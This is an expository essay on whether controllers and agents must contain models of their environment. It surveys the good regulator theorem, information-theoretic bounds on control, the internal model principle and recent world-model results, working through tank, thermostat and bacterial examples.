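The theorem assumes that the regulator has perfect information. Conant and Ashby's introduction describes a regulator that somehow learns about disturbances, but, as Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, their proof lets the regulator respond directly to the state S. A device that merely copies S to its output then counts as a model of the system, however complicated the system is. In the earlier cart example, the difficult part was working out the velocity from the position readings, whereas the theorem assumes that the velocity is already known. Li and colleagues also consider the theorem's premises very unlikely to hold in real settings.

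A regulator can also keep the entropy of its outcomes low and still fail. In the table, a regulator that takes B in state 1, C in state 2 and A in state 3 always gets Z = 2. Its outcomes have zero entropy, so by the theorem's criterion it is as good as the regulator that always gets Z = 1, even if 1 is the setpoint. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tries to keep them clean sometimes fails, so its results vary. One that does nothing gets streets full of garbage every time, so it is better by the theorem's criterion.

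One reply was that Z can be any variable, so we could attach random coin flips to each outcome, with more flips for worse outcomes. Minimising the entropy would then also avoid bad outcomes. Another commenter found that this construction needed a correction, and its proposer agreed that the 1970 proof doesn't cover it. The construction also requires someone to decide beforehand which outcomes are bad.

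The theorem also covers only a single decision, with no later consequences. The tank's best long-horizon controller, which removes 61.8% of the deviation at each step, is not optimal in Conant and Ashby's sense, because removing the whole deviation would make the next level perfectly predictable and so lower its entropy. The controller removes less because pumping is penalized, and the theorem leaves out this penalty unless someone builds it into Z.

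Whether the theorem omits feedback is more disputed. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to errors from those that respond to the causes of errors. A cow's brain responds to an error when it increases heat production because the blood has cooled. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, its skin senses the cold before the blood cools, and the temperature in its brain rises without falling first. Conant and Ashby considered error control "primitive", since an error must occur before the regulator can respond, but they maintained that the theorem covers both types. Wentworth told a commenter that the theorem's content is trivial for feedback control.

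### An argument about thermostats

Alfred Harwood wrote an explanation of the theorem and then a more general version, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025). In a comment on the general version, Richard Kennaway asked for a practical example of a system to which the theorem applies. He objected that nothing in the theorem determines what value Z should have, that the theorem leaves out time, that the regulator has no access to Z, and that Z has no effect on S.

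A room thermostat, which senses the outcome (the room temperature) but not the disturbance (the weather), differs on all these points. In the discussion of Harwood's earlier explanation, Kennaway had concluded that the theorem does not apply to any system that senses the variable it controls, and therefore does not apply to any control system.

Harwood accepted that the theorem describes a toy model and could not offer a practical example that met all the objections. But he thought one could represent feedback as a chain of single decisions, each starting from the temperature that the previous one produced. A regulator that knows the state and the system's dynamics also doesn't need to see the outcome, because it can predict it. Low entropy is often necessary for success, though not sufficient. A thermostat that left the room anywhere between −25 and 75 °C with equal probability would average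 25 °C, but a better one would keep the room in a much narrower range.

Kennaway answered that a worse thermostat could keep the room in an equally narrow range around 40 °C. He also rejected the chain of decisions, because a thermostat works in continuous time and responds to the outcome, not the disturbance.

Harwood's chain is a reasonable description of many controllers, since engineers analyse feedback in discrete steps, as in the tank example. But it doesn't support the claim in the paper's title. If we treat each temperature reading as the state, the theorem implies only that the best controller always responds to the same reading in the same way. A stuck switch also does this, but an ordinary thermostat with hysteresis doesn't, because its switch may be on or off at 20 °C.

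### Regulators that see only part of the state

Harwood's more general version removes the assumption of perfect information. The regulator receives an observation X, which may reveal only part of the state S, such as the first five bits of a ten-bit string. Each observation makes some states more probable and others less, and the resulting probabilities are the posterior.

Wentworth had already proved a version of this for regulators that maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcome on some scale. Such a regulator can choose the best action for each observation separately. Minimising entropy is harder, because the best action for one observation can depend on the actions chosen for others. Suppose a regulator always gets Z = 1 after one observation and Z = 2 after another. The entropy of Z is zero given either observation, but if the two are equally likely, the overall entropy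 is 1 bit.

Harwood's proof deals with this by changing the response to one observation at a time. Suppose that after a certain observation, the regulator takes action a with some probability and action b otherwise. The overall distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of the distributions from always taking a and always taking b after that observation. If those two distributions differ, the mixture has more entropy than the weighted average of their entropies, so at least one of the fixed choices gives lower entropy than randomising. An optimal regulator therefore randomises only when the choice doesn't affect the distribution of outcomes.

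By similar reasoning, a regulator without unnecessary complexity takes the same action after any two observations that lead to the same posterior. It therefore behaves like a regulator that calculates the posterior and acts on it alone.

Harwood stresses that this result concerns the regulator's behaviour and does not show what is inside it. For example, the two-coefficient formula for the tank with a noisy sensor behaves exactly like a Kalman filter followed by a gain. The formula stores an estimate, but only because the tank's readings arrive in sequence, and Harwood's theorem doesn't involve a sequence of readings.

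### Wentworth's repair

To show that something inside a regulator must be a model, Wentworth added a gap between observing and acting. The regulator first receives data X and stores a summary of it, M. It then receives data Y, which determines the decision it faces. Finally, it acts using only M and Y.

Suppose a mechanic inspects a machine in the morning to see whether a part is worn. In the afternoon an order arrives, and the mechanic must decide whether to replace the part before running the machine. A worn part will fail and cost 100. Replacing the part costs 50 if the order is urgent and 20 if it isn't. The mechanic should replace the part whenever 100 times the chance that it is worn exceeds the cost of replacing it.

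| Inspection result | Chance that the part is worn | Urgent order | Ordinary order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | keep | keep |
| 2 | 10% | keep | keep |
| 3 | 40% | keep | replace |
| 4 | 80% | replace | replace |

If every order is urgent, the mechanic needs to remember only whether the result was 4. If both kinds of order can arrive, the mechanic must also distinguish result 3 from results 1 and 2. The mechanic never needs to distinguish 1 from 2, so the shortest sufficient note has three possible values, one for each different posterior.

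Wentworth's proof generalizes this argument. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the same action is best whatever Y turns out to be, so storing them differently would waste memory. If they lead to different posteriors, and the best actions differ for some Y, a regulator that stored them identically would sometimes choose the wrong action. M is therefore equivalent to the posterior, in the sense that it has the same value for two observations exactly when their posteriors are the same.

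The theorem requires four conditions:

- The regulator maximises expected utility.
- Some information arrives early, and the regulator must keep it until it acts.
- Storing information is costly, so the regulator keeps no more than it needs.
- For any two different posteriors, the later data can present a decision in which the best actions differ.

A commenter objected to calling M a model. The mechanic's note might contain only the labels "low", "middle" and "high". If the chances were 5%, 30% and 90%, the mechanic would write the same notes and make the same decisions, so one can't recover the posterior from M alone. The commenter argued that one can recover it from M together with the regulator's rule for using M, if the range of possible decisions is rich enough. On this view, the regulator as a whole contains the model.

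The posterior also covers only what the regulator was uncertain about. The mechanic's note doesn't describe what happens when a worn part stays in the machine, because that never varies. M is therefore a state estimate, not a transition model. It would include knowledge of the environment's dynamics only if the dynamics were uncertain. For instance, a controller that didn't know whether a litre raised the tank's level by 0.5 cm or 1 cm might learn this from its early data, and it would then need to remember the answer.

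This possibility is why the theorem interests AI researchers. One could treat a neural network's training data as X, its weights as M, and its later inputs as Y. A commenter argued that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks should therefore build internal models. Wentworth thought the reasoning basically correct, but warned that applying the theorem to any particular network would require carefully matching the network's parts to those in the theorem. The commenter also noted that training may not present every relevant decision, so the weights would keep only the information that had mattered in training so far.

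### Does the repair apply to a controller with one setpoint?

The tank's multiplier maximises expected utility in the required sense because it achieves the lowest expected penalty. But real controllers are seldom exactly optimal, and even a slightly suboptimal one can store less. If the four inspection results are equally likely, and so are the two kinds of order, the best mechanic's average cost is 21.25. A mechanic who writes the same note for results 3 and 4, and replaces the part after either, has an average cost of 22.50, only 6% more, even though the note no longer determines the posterior.

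Often, a controller receives no early information that it needs to store for later. The original tank's controller has nothing to store, but the controllers for the tank with a delayed pump and the cart with an unmeasured velocity do have such information.

Memory is rarely so scarce that an engineer would try to save every bit. Of the four conditions, minimal memory matters least, because a regulator that meets the other three and has memory to spare must still store enough to determine the posterior. It may also store other things, such as the number of the inspection result.

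A controller with a fixed setpoint usually fails the requirement for many possible decisions. In the tank with a noisy sensor, suppose that two histories give the same best estimate, that the level is 1 cm too high, but the estimate is almost certain after one history and much less certain after the other. The posteriors differ, but the best action in both cases is to remove 0.618 litres, so the controller needs to store only the estimate and not its reliability. If it might later receive an order to make sure that the tank doesn't overflow, it would need to store the reliability too, because that would affect the best action.

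So Wentworth's theorem does not require a controller with one setpoint to contain a full model of its environment, but it requires more of a controller that may have to pursue any of many goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result about such agents, which a later section examines.

### How much information does control require?

Some researchers have asked how much information a controller must have about its environment, whatever form it takes. The best-known answer is an inequality from Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, which they first published in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). If S is the state before the controller acts, R its action and Z the state afterwards, then

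H(S) − H(Z) ≤ B + I(S; R)

The left-hand side is the reduction in entropy. I(S; R) is the mutual information between the state and the action. B is the largest reduction that a blind controller, one whose action does not depend on the state, could achieve from any starting distribution. So each bit of information about the state allows at most one more bit of entropy reduction.

To see why, suppose we group the occasions on which the controller acts by the action it took. A blind controller could take the same action throughout a group, so the entropy within each group cannot fall by more than B. Knowing which group an occasion belongs to reduces the uncertainty about S by I(S; R) on average. Combining the groups cannot bring the entropy of Z below its average within the groups. The states in each group have a different distribution from the states as a whole, so B must cover every possible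 starting distribution.

In one guessing game, a computer picks a string of five bits at random, and a player, who may first see some of those bits, enters a string. The computer outputs 00000 if the two strings match and the string it picked otherwise. The player tries to make the entropy of the output as low as possible. A good strategy is to copy the visible bits and fill in the rest with 1s.

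For this game, B is 1 bit. A blind player achieves it if the computer picks 00000 or 11111, each with probability 1/2, because entering 11111 then always makes the output 00000. The table shows what the inequality implies when all 32 strings are equally likely.

| Bits the player sees | Entropy of the output | Reduction in entropy | Information that the inequality guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
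| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

An observer who saw only the results could be sure that the player in the last row had at least 4 bits of information. For the player who sees four bits, the inequality guarantees only 1.17 bits. The observer could raise this bound by testing the player only on strings that end in 1. The player's strategy would then succeed every time and remove all 4 bits of entropy, so the inequality would guarantee at least 3 bits of information.

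Extending the inequality to long horizons is difficult. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the many-step version as "very weak". This version adds up the information each action carries about the state at that step but leaves out the links between current actions and earlier measurements, so it holds for some strategies and may fail for others. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the one-step analysis beyond entropy to convex cost functions, including squared deviation.

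### Steering towards a goal

Touchette and Lloyd's inequality uses entropy, so, like the good regulator theorem, it doesn't depend on what the outcome is. *Goal directed optimisation requires information* (2026) replaces entropy with distance from a goal, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. A controller's loss measures how far its actual outcomes are from that distribution. The goal can be a single outcome, but it doesn't have to be. A good poker player, for example, may need to raise, call and fold with certain probabilities to avoid being predictable.

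The main example is about an umbrella. It rains half the time, and an agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. It succeeds only if it goes out with the right equipment for the weather. For this goal, the loss is

average over rain and no rain of log₂(1/probability of success)

An agent that knows nothing about the weather can do no better than toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella. It succeeds half the time in either weather, so its loss is 1 bit. An agent that always succeeds has a loss of zero, so the new theorem implies that its actions must carry at least 1 bit of information about the weather, exactly the amount needed to know whether it is raining.

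The theorem includes a correction for agents that sometimes fail, because without it, the claim that each bit of improvement in loss requires at least one bit of information about the weather would be false. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time in either weather has a loss of 0.014 bits, which is 0.986 bits lower than the coin-tosser's. But if all its failures come from choosing the wrong equipment, its actions carry only 0.92 bits of information about the weather.

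Touchette and Lloyd's inequality guarantees nothing in this example. An agent that always stays at home always fails, so its outcome has zero entropy. It has removed the full 1 bit of uncertainty in the weather without looking outside. No agent can remove more, even one that always dresses correctly for the weather, so none exceeds the blind baseline. The new theorem avoids this problem because staying at home doesn't help an agent reach the goal.

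The new baseline is also easier to calculate than Touchette and Lloyd's B, which requires a search over every possible starting distribution. It uses the actual distribution and measures how well an agent could do with less information. The 2026 work gives a step-by-step procedure that approaches the baseline's value, as long as every outcome in the goal is achievable.

### Why information is not a predictive model

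The information in both bounds is about the environment's present state. An agent can decide correctly whether to take an umbrella by following the rule "if wet, take it", without representing what umbrellas do. Such information is a "model" only in the weakest sense described earlier, a state that correlates with the environment.

Touchette and Lloyd give the example of a proportional controller, which measures a quantity to a certain precision and subtracts the measurement. Suppose a tank's level is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 16 cm, and the sensor can tell only which 1-cm interval it is in. The measurement provides 4 bits of information. After the correction, the level lies within a range of 1 cm, so the entropy has fallen by 4 bits. A blind controller could not reduce the entropy at all, since adding or removing a fixed amount of water only shifts the range. The proportional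 controller uses its information as efficiently as the inequality allows by subtracting, without predicting anything.

Information can also be useless. If a player in the guessing game sees all five bits and enters the opposite of each, the player has 5 bits of information about the computer's string but never matches it. The output is then as random as if nobody had played.

A predictive model needs information about how the environment responds to actions. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much of this information an optimal policy carries. They consider an environment with n states and m actions, where every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand. They prove that if a deterministic policy is optimal for some reward that is not the same in every state, it provides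 exactly n × log₂(m) bits about those probabilities.

Before we know anything about the environment, each of the m actions is equally likely to be the best one in each state. Learning which one is best therefore provides log₂(m) bits, and the policy contains this information for all n states, which gives the formula.

With 10 states and 4 actions, the policy carries 20 bits. Listing the next state for all 40 state-action pairs would take about 133 bits, even if each action had only one possible result in each state. The policy therefore leaves most of the environment's dynamics undetermined. The 20-bit figure also assumes that all environments are equally likely. As in the example of the tanks with the same gain, a policy may carry no information about which environment it is for if the possible environments and goals happen to match up.

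The length of the horizon does not change the total amount of information in an optimal policy. *How much information does an optimal policy contain*, an informal companion to the paper, explains that the formula is the same whether the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, a long-run average or a total over a limited time. A longer horizon changes which facts about the environment the policy reflects, because later consequences begin to affect which action is best. But a table that lists one of m actions for each of n states can hold at most n × log₂(m) bits for any horizon.

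## Must a controller that removes lasting errors reproduce what causes them?

The tank's optimal rule, u = −0.618x, copes with random disturbances as long as they average zero. Suppose instead that someone leaves a hose running into the tank, which raises the level by an extra 1 cm at every step:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w, where w = 1

The level rises until the pump removes as much water as the hose adds, then stays there. This happens at a deviation of 1.618 cm, because 0.618 × 1.618 = 1. Each further step adds 2.618 to the sum of squared deviations, so without discounting the sum grows without limit. A gain of k leaves a lasting error of 1/k cm, but the tank becomes unstable at a gain of 2, so no gain can bring the error below 0.5 cm.

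### Integral control at work

An integral term removes the error completely. Here it removes an extra 0.1 litres for each centimetre in z, the running total of past deviations:

u(t) = −0.618x(t) − 0.1z(t)
z(t+1) = z(t) + x(t)

The table starts with the level at its setpoint, just as the hose begins to run.

| Step | Deviation without the integral term | Deviation with it | Stored sum z |
|---|---|---|---|
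| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.53 | 1.43 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 1.12 | 5.12 |
| 10 | 1.62 | 0.32 | 8.87 |
| 20 | 1.62 | 0.01 | 9.97 |

The deviation goes to zero and the stored sum settles at 10. The integral term then removes 0.1 × 10 = 1 litre per step, which exactly cancels the hose. After 100 steps, the squared deviations add up to 259 without the integral term and about 10 with it. (The penalty on pumping keeps growing in both cases, since any controller that holds the level steady must remove a litre at every step.)

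A designer who knew about the hose could get the same result without memory by building in a constant, as in u = −0.618x − 1. But this works only if the designer knows exactly how much the hose adds and how much a litre changes the level. If the hose adds 1.2 cm per step instead of 1, the level settles 0.32 cm too high. If a litre changes the level by 2 cm instead of 1, it settles 0.81 cm too low. The integral controller removes the error in both cases, and its stored sum settles at 12 in the first and 5 in the second. It removes the error for any constant flow, and for any tank in which a litre raises the level by less than about 3.5 cm.

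The stored sum passes the earlier test for a state estimate. When the deviation is zero, the sensor gives the same reading whatever the flow from the hose, but the stored sum depends on that flow. The sum tracks the correction that the flow requires, so the same hose produces a sum of 10 in one tank and 5 in the other.

### Disturbances that change over time

An integral term works because the flow is constant. If the flow increases by 0.1 cm at every step, the stored sum has to grow by 1 at every step to match it, which requires a permanent deviation of 1 cm. A second integrator, which adds up the first one's totals, can remove that error.

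Now suppose water flows in and out of the tank in a repeating cycle, changing the level by 0, 1, 1, 0, −1 and −1 cm. These numbers are samples of a sine wave with a period of six steps, and each one equals the previous value minus the value before that. Adding a single integrator to the plain multiplier raises the average squared deviation from 0.87 to 1.09, because the integrator responds too late to a flow that keeps reversing.

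What works is an oscillator with the same period:

u(t) = −0.618x(t) + s(t)
s(t+1) = s(t) − s(t−1) + 0.4x(t)

The deviation stays below 0.05 cm from the tenth step on and shrinks to zero. The last term in the second line then vanishes, and s repeats the cycle 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 by itself. This cycle is the exact opposite of the flow. Each disturbance in these examples follows a simple rule, and the controller that cancels it contains a memory that follows the same rule when the deviation is zero.

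| Disturbance | Rule it follows | Memory that removes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | w(t+1) = w(t) | One integrator |
| Steadily growing | w(t+1) = 2w(t) − w(t−1) | Two integrators |
| Sine wave, period 6 | w(t+1) = w(t) − w(t−1) | Oscillator, period 6 |

The oscillator is as specialised as the integrator. If the wave has a period of seven steps, the deviation keeps swinging indefinitely with 63% of the wave's amplitude. If the flow is constant at 1 cm per step, the deviation settles at 4.6 cm under the oscillating controller, nearly three times as much as under the plain multiplier.

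### The internal model principle

A short argument shows why the memory has to match the disturbance. Suppose the deviation is the controller's only input and has gone to zero. The controller then receives zero at every step, whatever the hose is doing, yet it must keep producing the action that cancels the hose, so that action can only come from its memory. To cancel a constant flow, the memory must sustain a constant output with no input, which is what an integrator does. To cancel a sine wave, it must produce a sine wave with no input, so it must contain an oscillator of the right frequency. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2021) derives a general form of this argument that also covers nonlinear systems, and concludes that such a controller contains a model of the input needed to hold the deviation at zero.

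Adding a flow meter to the hose lets the controller use the rule u = −0.618x − w, which cancels any flow, constant or not, without storing anything. But like the built-in constant, this rule leaves an error if a litre doesn't raise the level by exactly 1 cm.

Francis and Wonham closed this gap in 1976 with a theorem now known as the internal model principle. It assumes that the controlled system is linear and that a linear source generates the disturbances and any changes in the setpoint. It also requires the controller to bring the deviation to exactly zero in the long run, even if the properties of the controlled system change slightly. Under these conditions, the controller must use feedback of the controlled quantity, and the feedback path must contain "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals" (quoted by Bin and colleagues). Exogenous signals, such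 as the flow from the hose, come from outside. "Reduplicated" allows for systems in which several controlled quantities each need a copy of the model. Wonham (2018) describes the result as generalising the integral term in ordinary industrial controllers, which handles constant signals, to signals from any linear source.

A controller with an approximate model of the disturbance leaves a small error instead of none. For example, if the integrator leaks and keeps only 99% of its total at each step, the tank settles 0.09 cm above its setpoint, compared with 1.62 cm without any integral term. A controller that is allowed to leave a large error doesn't need this kind of model at all.

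### A model of the hose, not the tank

The principle requires a controller to reproduce only the source of the outside signals, which engineers call the exosystem, and not the system it controls. The integral controller works on a wide range of tanks because nothing in it describes the tank, but its designer still needs to know whether the pump raises or lowers the level.

Research on animal movement shows that a model of the controlled system and a model of external signals can have different uses. Bin and colleagues describe an experiment by Mehta and Schaal in which people balanced a virtual upright pendulum, even through half-second periods when they could not see it. This suggests that the brain uses a model of the pendulum, the controlled system, to fill in for missing or late sensory information. The internal model principle gives no reason to expect such a model. It would apply to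 someone following a target that moves regularly, who could avoid lasting error only by reproducing the target's motion.

The principle also doesn't require the controller to have most of what a planner needs. In the terms used for the thermostat, the integral controller has a state estimate and a tiny transition model, in which the flow stays constant. The model doesn't include actions, because the pump doesn't affect the hose, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if the controller acted differently.

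### Integral control in bacteria

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards higher concentrations of chemical attractants, a behaviour called chemotaxis. After a step change in concentration, its signalling has to return to its usual level so that the bacterium can respond to the next change. Constant concentrations are like the constant flow from the hose, so the principle suggests looking for an integrator. Bin and colleagues report that models of bacterial chemotaxis can often be rewritten as integral feedback.

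The integrator may not be a separate part. One common arrangement in cells is a chemical input u that promotes two substances, x and y, where x holds back the production of y. With every rate constant set to 1, the equations are

rate of change of x = u − x
rate of change of y = u/x − y

For any constant input, y settles at 1. If the input doubles, y rises briefly, then x catches up and y returns to 1. The combination y − log(x) changes at the rate 1 − y, the deviation of y from its settled value, so it is an integrator, even though neither substance alone stores past errors. Bin and colleagues present a theorem by Sontag that guarantees such a hidden integrator, or the matching model for other signals, in a class of nonlinear systems that adapt perfectly. The class excludes systems that must handle ever-growing signals.

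Engineers have also built an integrator into living *E. coli*. In a design by Briat and colleagues, a cell makes one kind of molecule at a fixed rate and another at a rate proportional to the controlled quantity. The two kinds destroy each other one for one, so the difference between their numbers changes only when their production rates differ. This difference is therefore a running total of the deviation. Neither kind alone represents the total, so a biologist who looked for a model by testing one substance at a time would miss it.

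### The abstract version

The 1976 theorem depends on linear equations. In the same year, Wonham (1976), in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, proved a version for abstract machines that move from state to state, which Cai and Wonham later presented in a textbook. An online explainer, *The Internal Model Principle*, sets out its conditions in plain terms:

- The controller and its environment together stay within a set of good states.
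- While they are in those states, the controller's next state depends only on its own present state.
- Two different states of the whole system always lead, sooner or later, to different controller states.

The second condition comes from error feedback. A controller that responds only to errors receives no signal when there are none, so its output then depends only on its internal state.

These conditions imply that each state of the whole system, within the part of the good set where the system stays, has its own controller state. If two different system states shared a controller state, then by the second condition the controller would go through the same sequence of states from then on in both cases. But the third condition requires the two sequences to differ eventually. So anyone who knows the controller's state and how controller states match system states can work out the state of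 the environment, now and at every later step.

In the tank with the hose, for example, the stored sum stops changing once the deviation is zero, and different flows require different sums. A sum of 10 therefore corresponds to a flow of 1, and a sum of 20 to a flow of 2.

A commenter on the explainer wrote that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion, because if the controller's states eventually reveal the environment's state, and the controller's present state fixes all its later ones, then its present state must already reveal the environment's. The reply agreed, but added that Wonham claimed the assumptions hold naturally for real controllers that do their job. The explainer also points out that the third condition can always be met by relabelling, which counts two states as one if the controller never responds differently to them. In the extreme case, the controller and the environment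 each have a single state, and they match perfectly.

The linear theorem is less open to this complaint. It starts from a performance requirement, zero error despite changes in the controlled system, and derives an integrator or an oscillator that an engineer can find in the equations. The abstract version is more general because it assumes much of what the linear version proves.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, question two of the principle's assumptions. They doubt the first, that a good controller always runs by itself once it has reached its target. If there is noise and the target is a range instead of an exact value, the controller must keep responding to stay within the range, as an ordinary thermostat does. They find the second hard to motivate. It says that each state of the environment occurs together with only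 one state of the whole system. Without the second assumption, they can still prove that the controller models the combined system of environment, plant and controller, but not that it models the environment.

### A spring and a rock

Even where the assumptions hold, the resulting "model" may not be a model in any useful sense. Thobani (2024) argues this in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, using two counterexamples to the abstract version of the principle.

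One example is a bicycle with a suspension spring, riding over ground that gradually levels out. The ground is the exosystem, the frame is the plant and the spring is the controller. Each height of the ground compresses the spring to a different length, so the spring's states match the ground's. In the good states, the ground is level and the spring's length stays constant. The example meets every condition, yet the spring only reacts to the ground beneath it and couldn't be used on its own to predict the terrain.

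One might require a model to keep matching the environment even when cut off from it. Thobani's other example is meant to meet this requirement. High and low waves alternate on a beach. The first wave either throws a rock far up the beach or drags it to the seabed, and the rock stays where it lands. The rock gives off radiation in a reliable pattern, which serves as a clock. From the rock's position and this clock, one can work out whether the current wave is high or low. If we group the rock's states in the right way, they match the states of the waves, even though no wave has touched the rock since the first.

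But finding the right groups requires already knowing the waves. Thobani says that mappings between systems are easy to construct, and proposes that a genuine model must make predictions that the controller, or someone else, can use to succeed at a task. The rock does not use its supposed model for anything.

The integral controller does better by this standard. Its stored sum sets the rate of pumping, and if we changed the sum from 10 to 5, the level would rise. The sum is also a usable forecast that the flow will continue. The integrator therefore has a real model, though of something very small. Thobani's objection defeats the claim that the abstract theorem proves a need for genuine models, but it does not show that integrators lack them.

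### Proposed repairs

*Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* (2025) discusses what it would take to turn the principle into a proof that successful agents contain world models. One problem it raises is that the matching in the abstract theorem involves no cause and effect. Two accurate clocks in different towns match even though moving the hands of one wouldn't affect the other, whereas a useful model of the world should change when the world does.

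The integral controller passes this test, but only by violating the theorem's condition that the level is right. If the flow from the hose doubles, the stored sum rises from 10 to 20 because the level is wrong for a while. For this reason, the post recommends a theorem that covers bad states and how the controller gets out of them. It also recommends requiring randomness, since a controller that runs by itself cannot keep matching an unpredictable environment, and actions that affect the environment. The post doesn't prove such a theorem.

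*The Algorithmic Regulator* instead changes the definition of a model. It treats the world and the regulator as computer programs and measures the complexity of the world's output by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. A regulator is good if the output is simpler when the regulator is on than when it is off, and Δ is the difference in bits. The regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program makes the world's program shorter to describe, and the number of bits saved is the information the two programs share. The main theorem assumes that shorter programs are more probable beforehand. Under that assumption, the upper limit on the probability of a particular pair of programs roughly halves for each bit by which their shared information falls short of Δ.

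The theorem does not require linearity, an exact setpoint or a controller that runs by itself. But it limits the probability of each pair of machine and regulator separately, and many improbable pairs can be probable together. Suppose a machine prints a long random string unless someone holds down a button, which makes it print zeros. A regulator that holds down the button makes the output much simpler while sharing almost no information with the machine. There is one such machine for every random string, so the type is not improbable even though each machine is. Like Conant and Ashby's use of entropy, the theorem also fails to distinguish a level held at the setpoint from one stuck at the wrong value, because both are equally simple to describe.

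*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) replaces the single setpoint with a family of tasks, each of which depends on predicting the results of actions. It argues that earlier results rely on strong axioms or exactly optimal regulation, and instead assumes only that the agent's average performance is close to the best possible. If enough of the tasks have clear right answers, the agent's memory must distinguish the situations that call for different predictions. Such a memory is closer to what people usually mean by a model, but the conclusion depends on the range of prediction tasks, which a controller with one tank and one setpoint never faces.

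### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

The other way to avoid strong assumptions is to use a weaker definition of "model". Baltieri and colleagues take a controller that satisfies the internal model principle and assign a belief to each of its states: the set of all situations in which the controller could be in that state. They prove that these beliefs change as they should for a reasoner that tracks what is possible without assigning probabilities. Unusually, this reasoner learns nothing from its observations. In the tank, the deviation has gone to zero and stays there, so the controller's state already implies each reading.

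Virgo and colleagues extend the idea to any regulator, including one that sees only part of its environment and has to keep responding to it. They define the good set as every combination of regulator state and environment state that counts as success. A regulator is good if this set contains a non-empty subset that is forward-closed, meaning that the system never leaves it after entering.

Suppose a thermostat turns its heater on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, and otherwise leaves it as it is. The temperature rises by one degree per step with the heater on and falls by one degree with it off. The thermostat succeeds if the temperature stays between 19 and 21 °C.

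| Now | One step later |
|---|---|
| On, 19 °C | On, 20 °C |
| On, 20 °C | Off, 21 °C |
| Off, 21 °C | Off, 20 °C |
| Off, 20 °C | On, 19 °C |

These four combinations lead only to one another, so they are forward-closed. The table shows that the thermostat's "belief" is that the temperature is 19 or 20 °C when the switch is on, and 20 or 21 °C when it is off.

The beliefs also update correctly. Suppose the switch is on, so the thermostat believes that the temperature is 19 or 20 °C. After a step of heating, the temperature must be 20 or 21 °C, and the sensor shows which. If the reading is 21, the switch turns off and the new belief is 20 or 21 °C. If the reading is 20, the switch stays on and the belief is again 19 or 20 °C. Both new beliefs include the true temperature but are less precise than the evidence would justify. Virgo and colleagues allow this as forgetting, as long as the new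 belief includes every possibility consistent with the old belief and the new evidence.

The general proof follows the same steps. It defines the belief in each regulator state as the set of environment states paired with it in the group. If the group is forward-closed, every environment state in the present belief leads to a combination in the group, so the next environment state is in the next belief, as consistent updating requires. The reverse argument shows that consistent beliefs give a forward-closed group. Because the whole group lies within the good set, the regulator always believes that it is succeeding.

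Every regulator has a model in this sense, even the doorstop mentioned earlier, whose single belief is the full list of door positions in the group. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, who rules out suspects as evidence comes in and whose attributed beliefs would change with almost every clue. Most regulators fall somewhere in between. The thermostat has two beliefs, and the integral controller has a different one for every flow it can cancel. Because of the doorstop, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must always begin by building a model.

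Much of the content of these beliefs comes from the observer, who decides where the regulator ends and the environment begins, what counts as success, and which forward-closed group to use. If success means staying between 15 and 21 °C, the observer can use a larger group, and then the belief attributed to the same thermostat with its switch on is only that the temperature is between 15 and 20 °C. The observer also supplies the fact that heating raises the temperature by a degree per step. If the thermostat would work in another room, the theorem also lets us credit it with a model of that room, even if it has never been used there.

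However, the observer couldn't consistently attribute beliefs of this kind to a thermostat wired backwards if success still meant staying between 19 and 21 °C, because the room would leave that range from any starting point. The theorem therefore describes a fact about the thermostat and the room together, that the thermostat keeps the room's temperature within bounds. But it describes this fact in terms of beliefs without adding any new requirement for what must be inside the thermostat. It also covers only systems without randomness, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to random ones is not straightforward.

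## Does pursuing many long-horizon goals require knowing how the environment works?

A controller with one setpoint can be optimal with a single gain and no transition model. By contrast, Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent does well enough on a large family of multi-step goals, its choices reveal how its environment responds to actions. Someone who sets the agent's goals and sees only its first move for each one can work out the environment's transition probabilities, without looking inside the agent or observing the environment.

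### Goals made of sub-goals

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. It assumes that the transition probabilities never change, that the agent always sees the true state, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last condition rules out fatal mistakes, so the theorem would not apply if the cart in the earlier example were destroyed on hitting its buffer.

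A simple goal specifies which states or actions are acceptable and whether they must occur now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these sub-goals that the agent must complete in order, and its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps that must all work, or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how likely each is to succeed.

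The agent is a deterministic policy that chooses an action based on the history so far and a goal. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy, where δ is the agent's failure rate. If the best policy would repair the machine or find the engineer 50% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 45% of the time.

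### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

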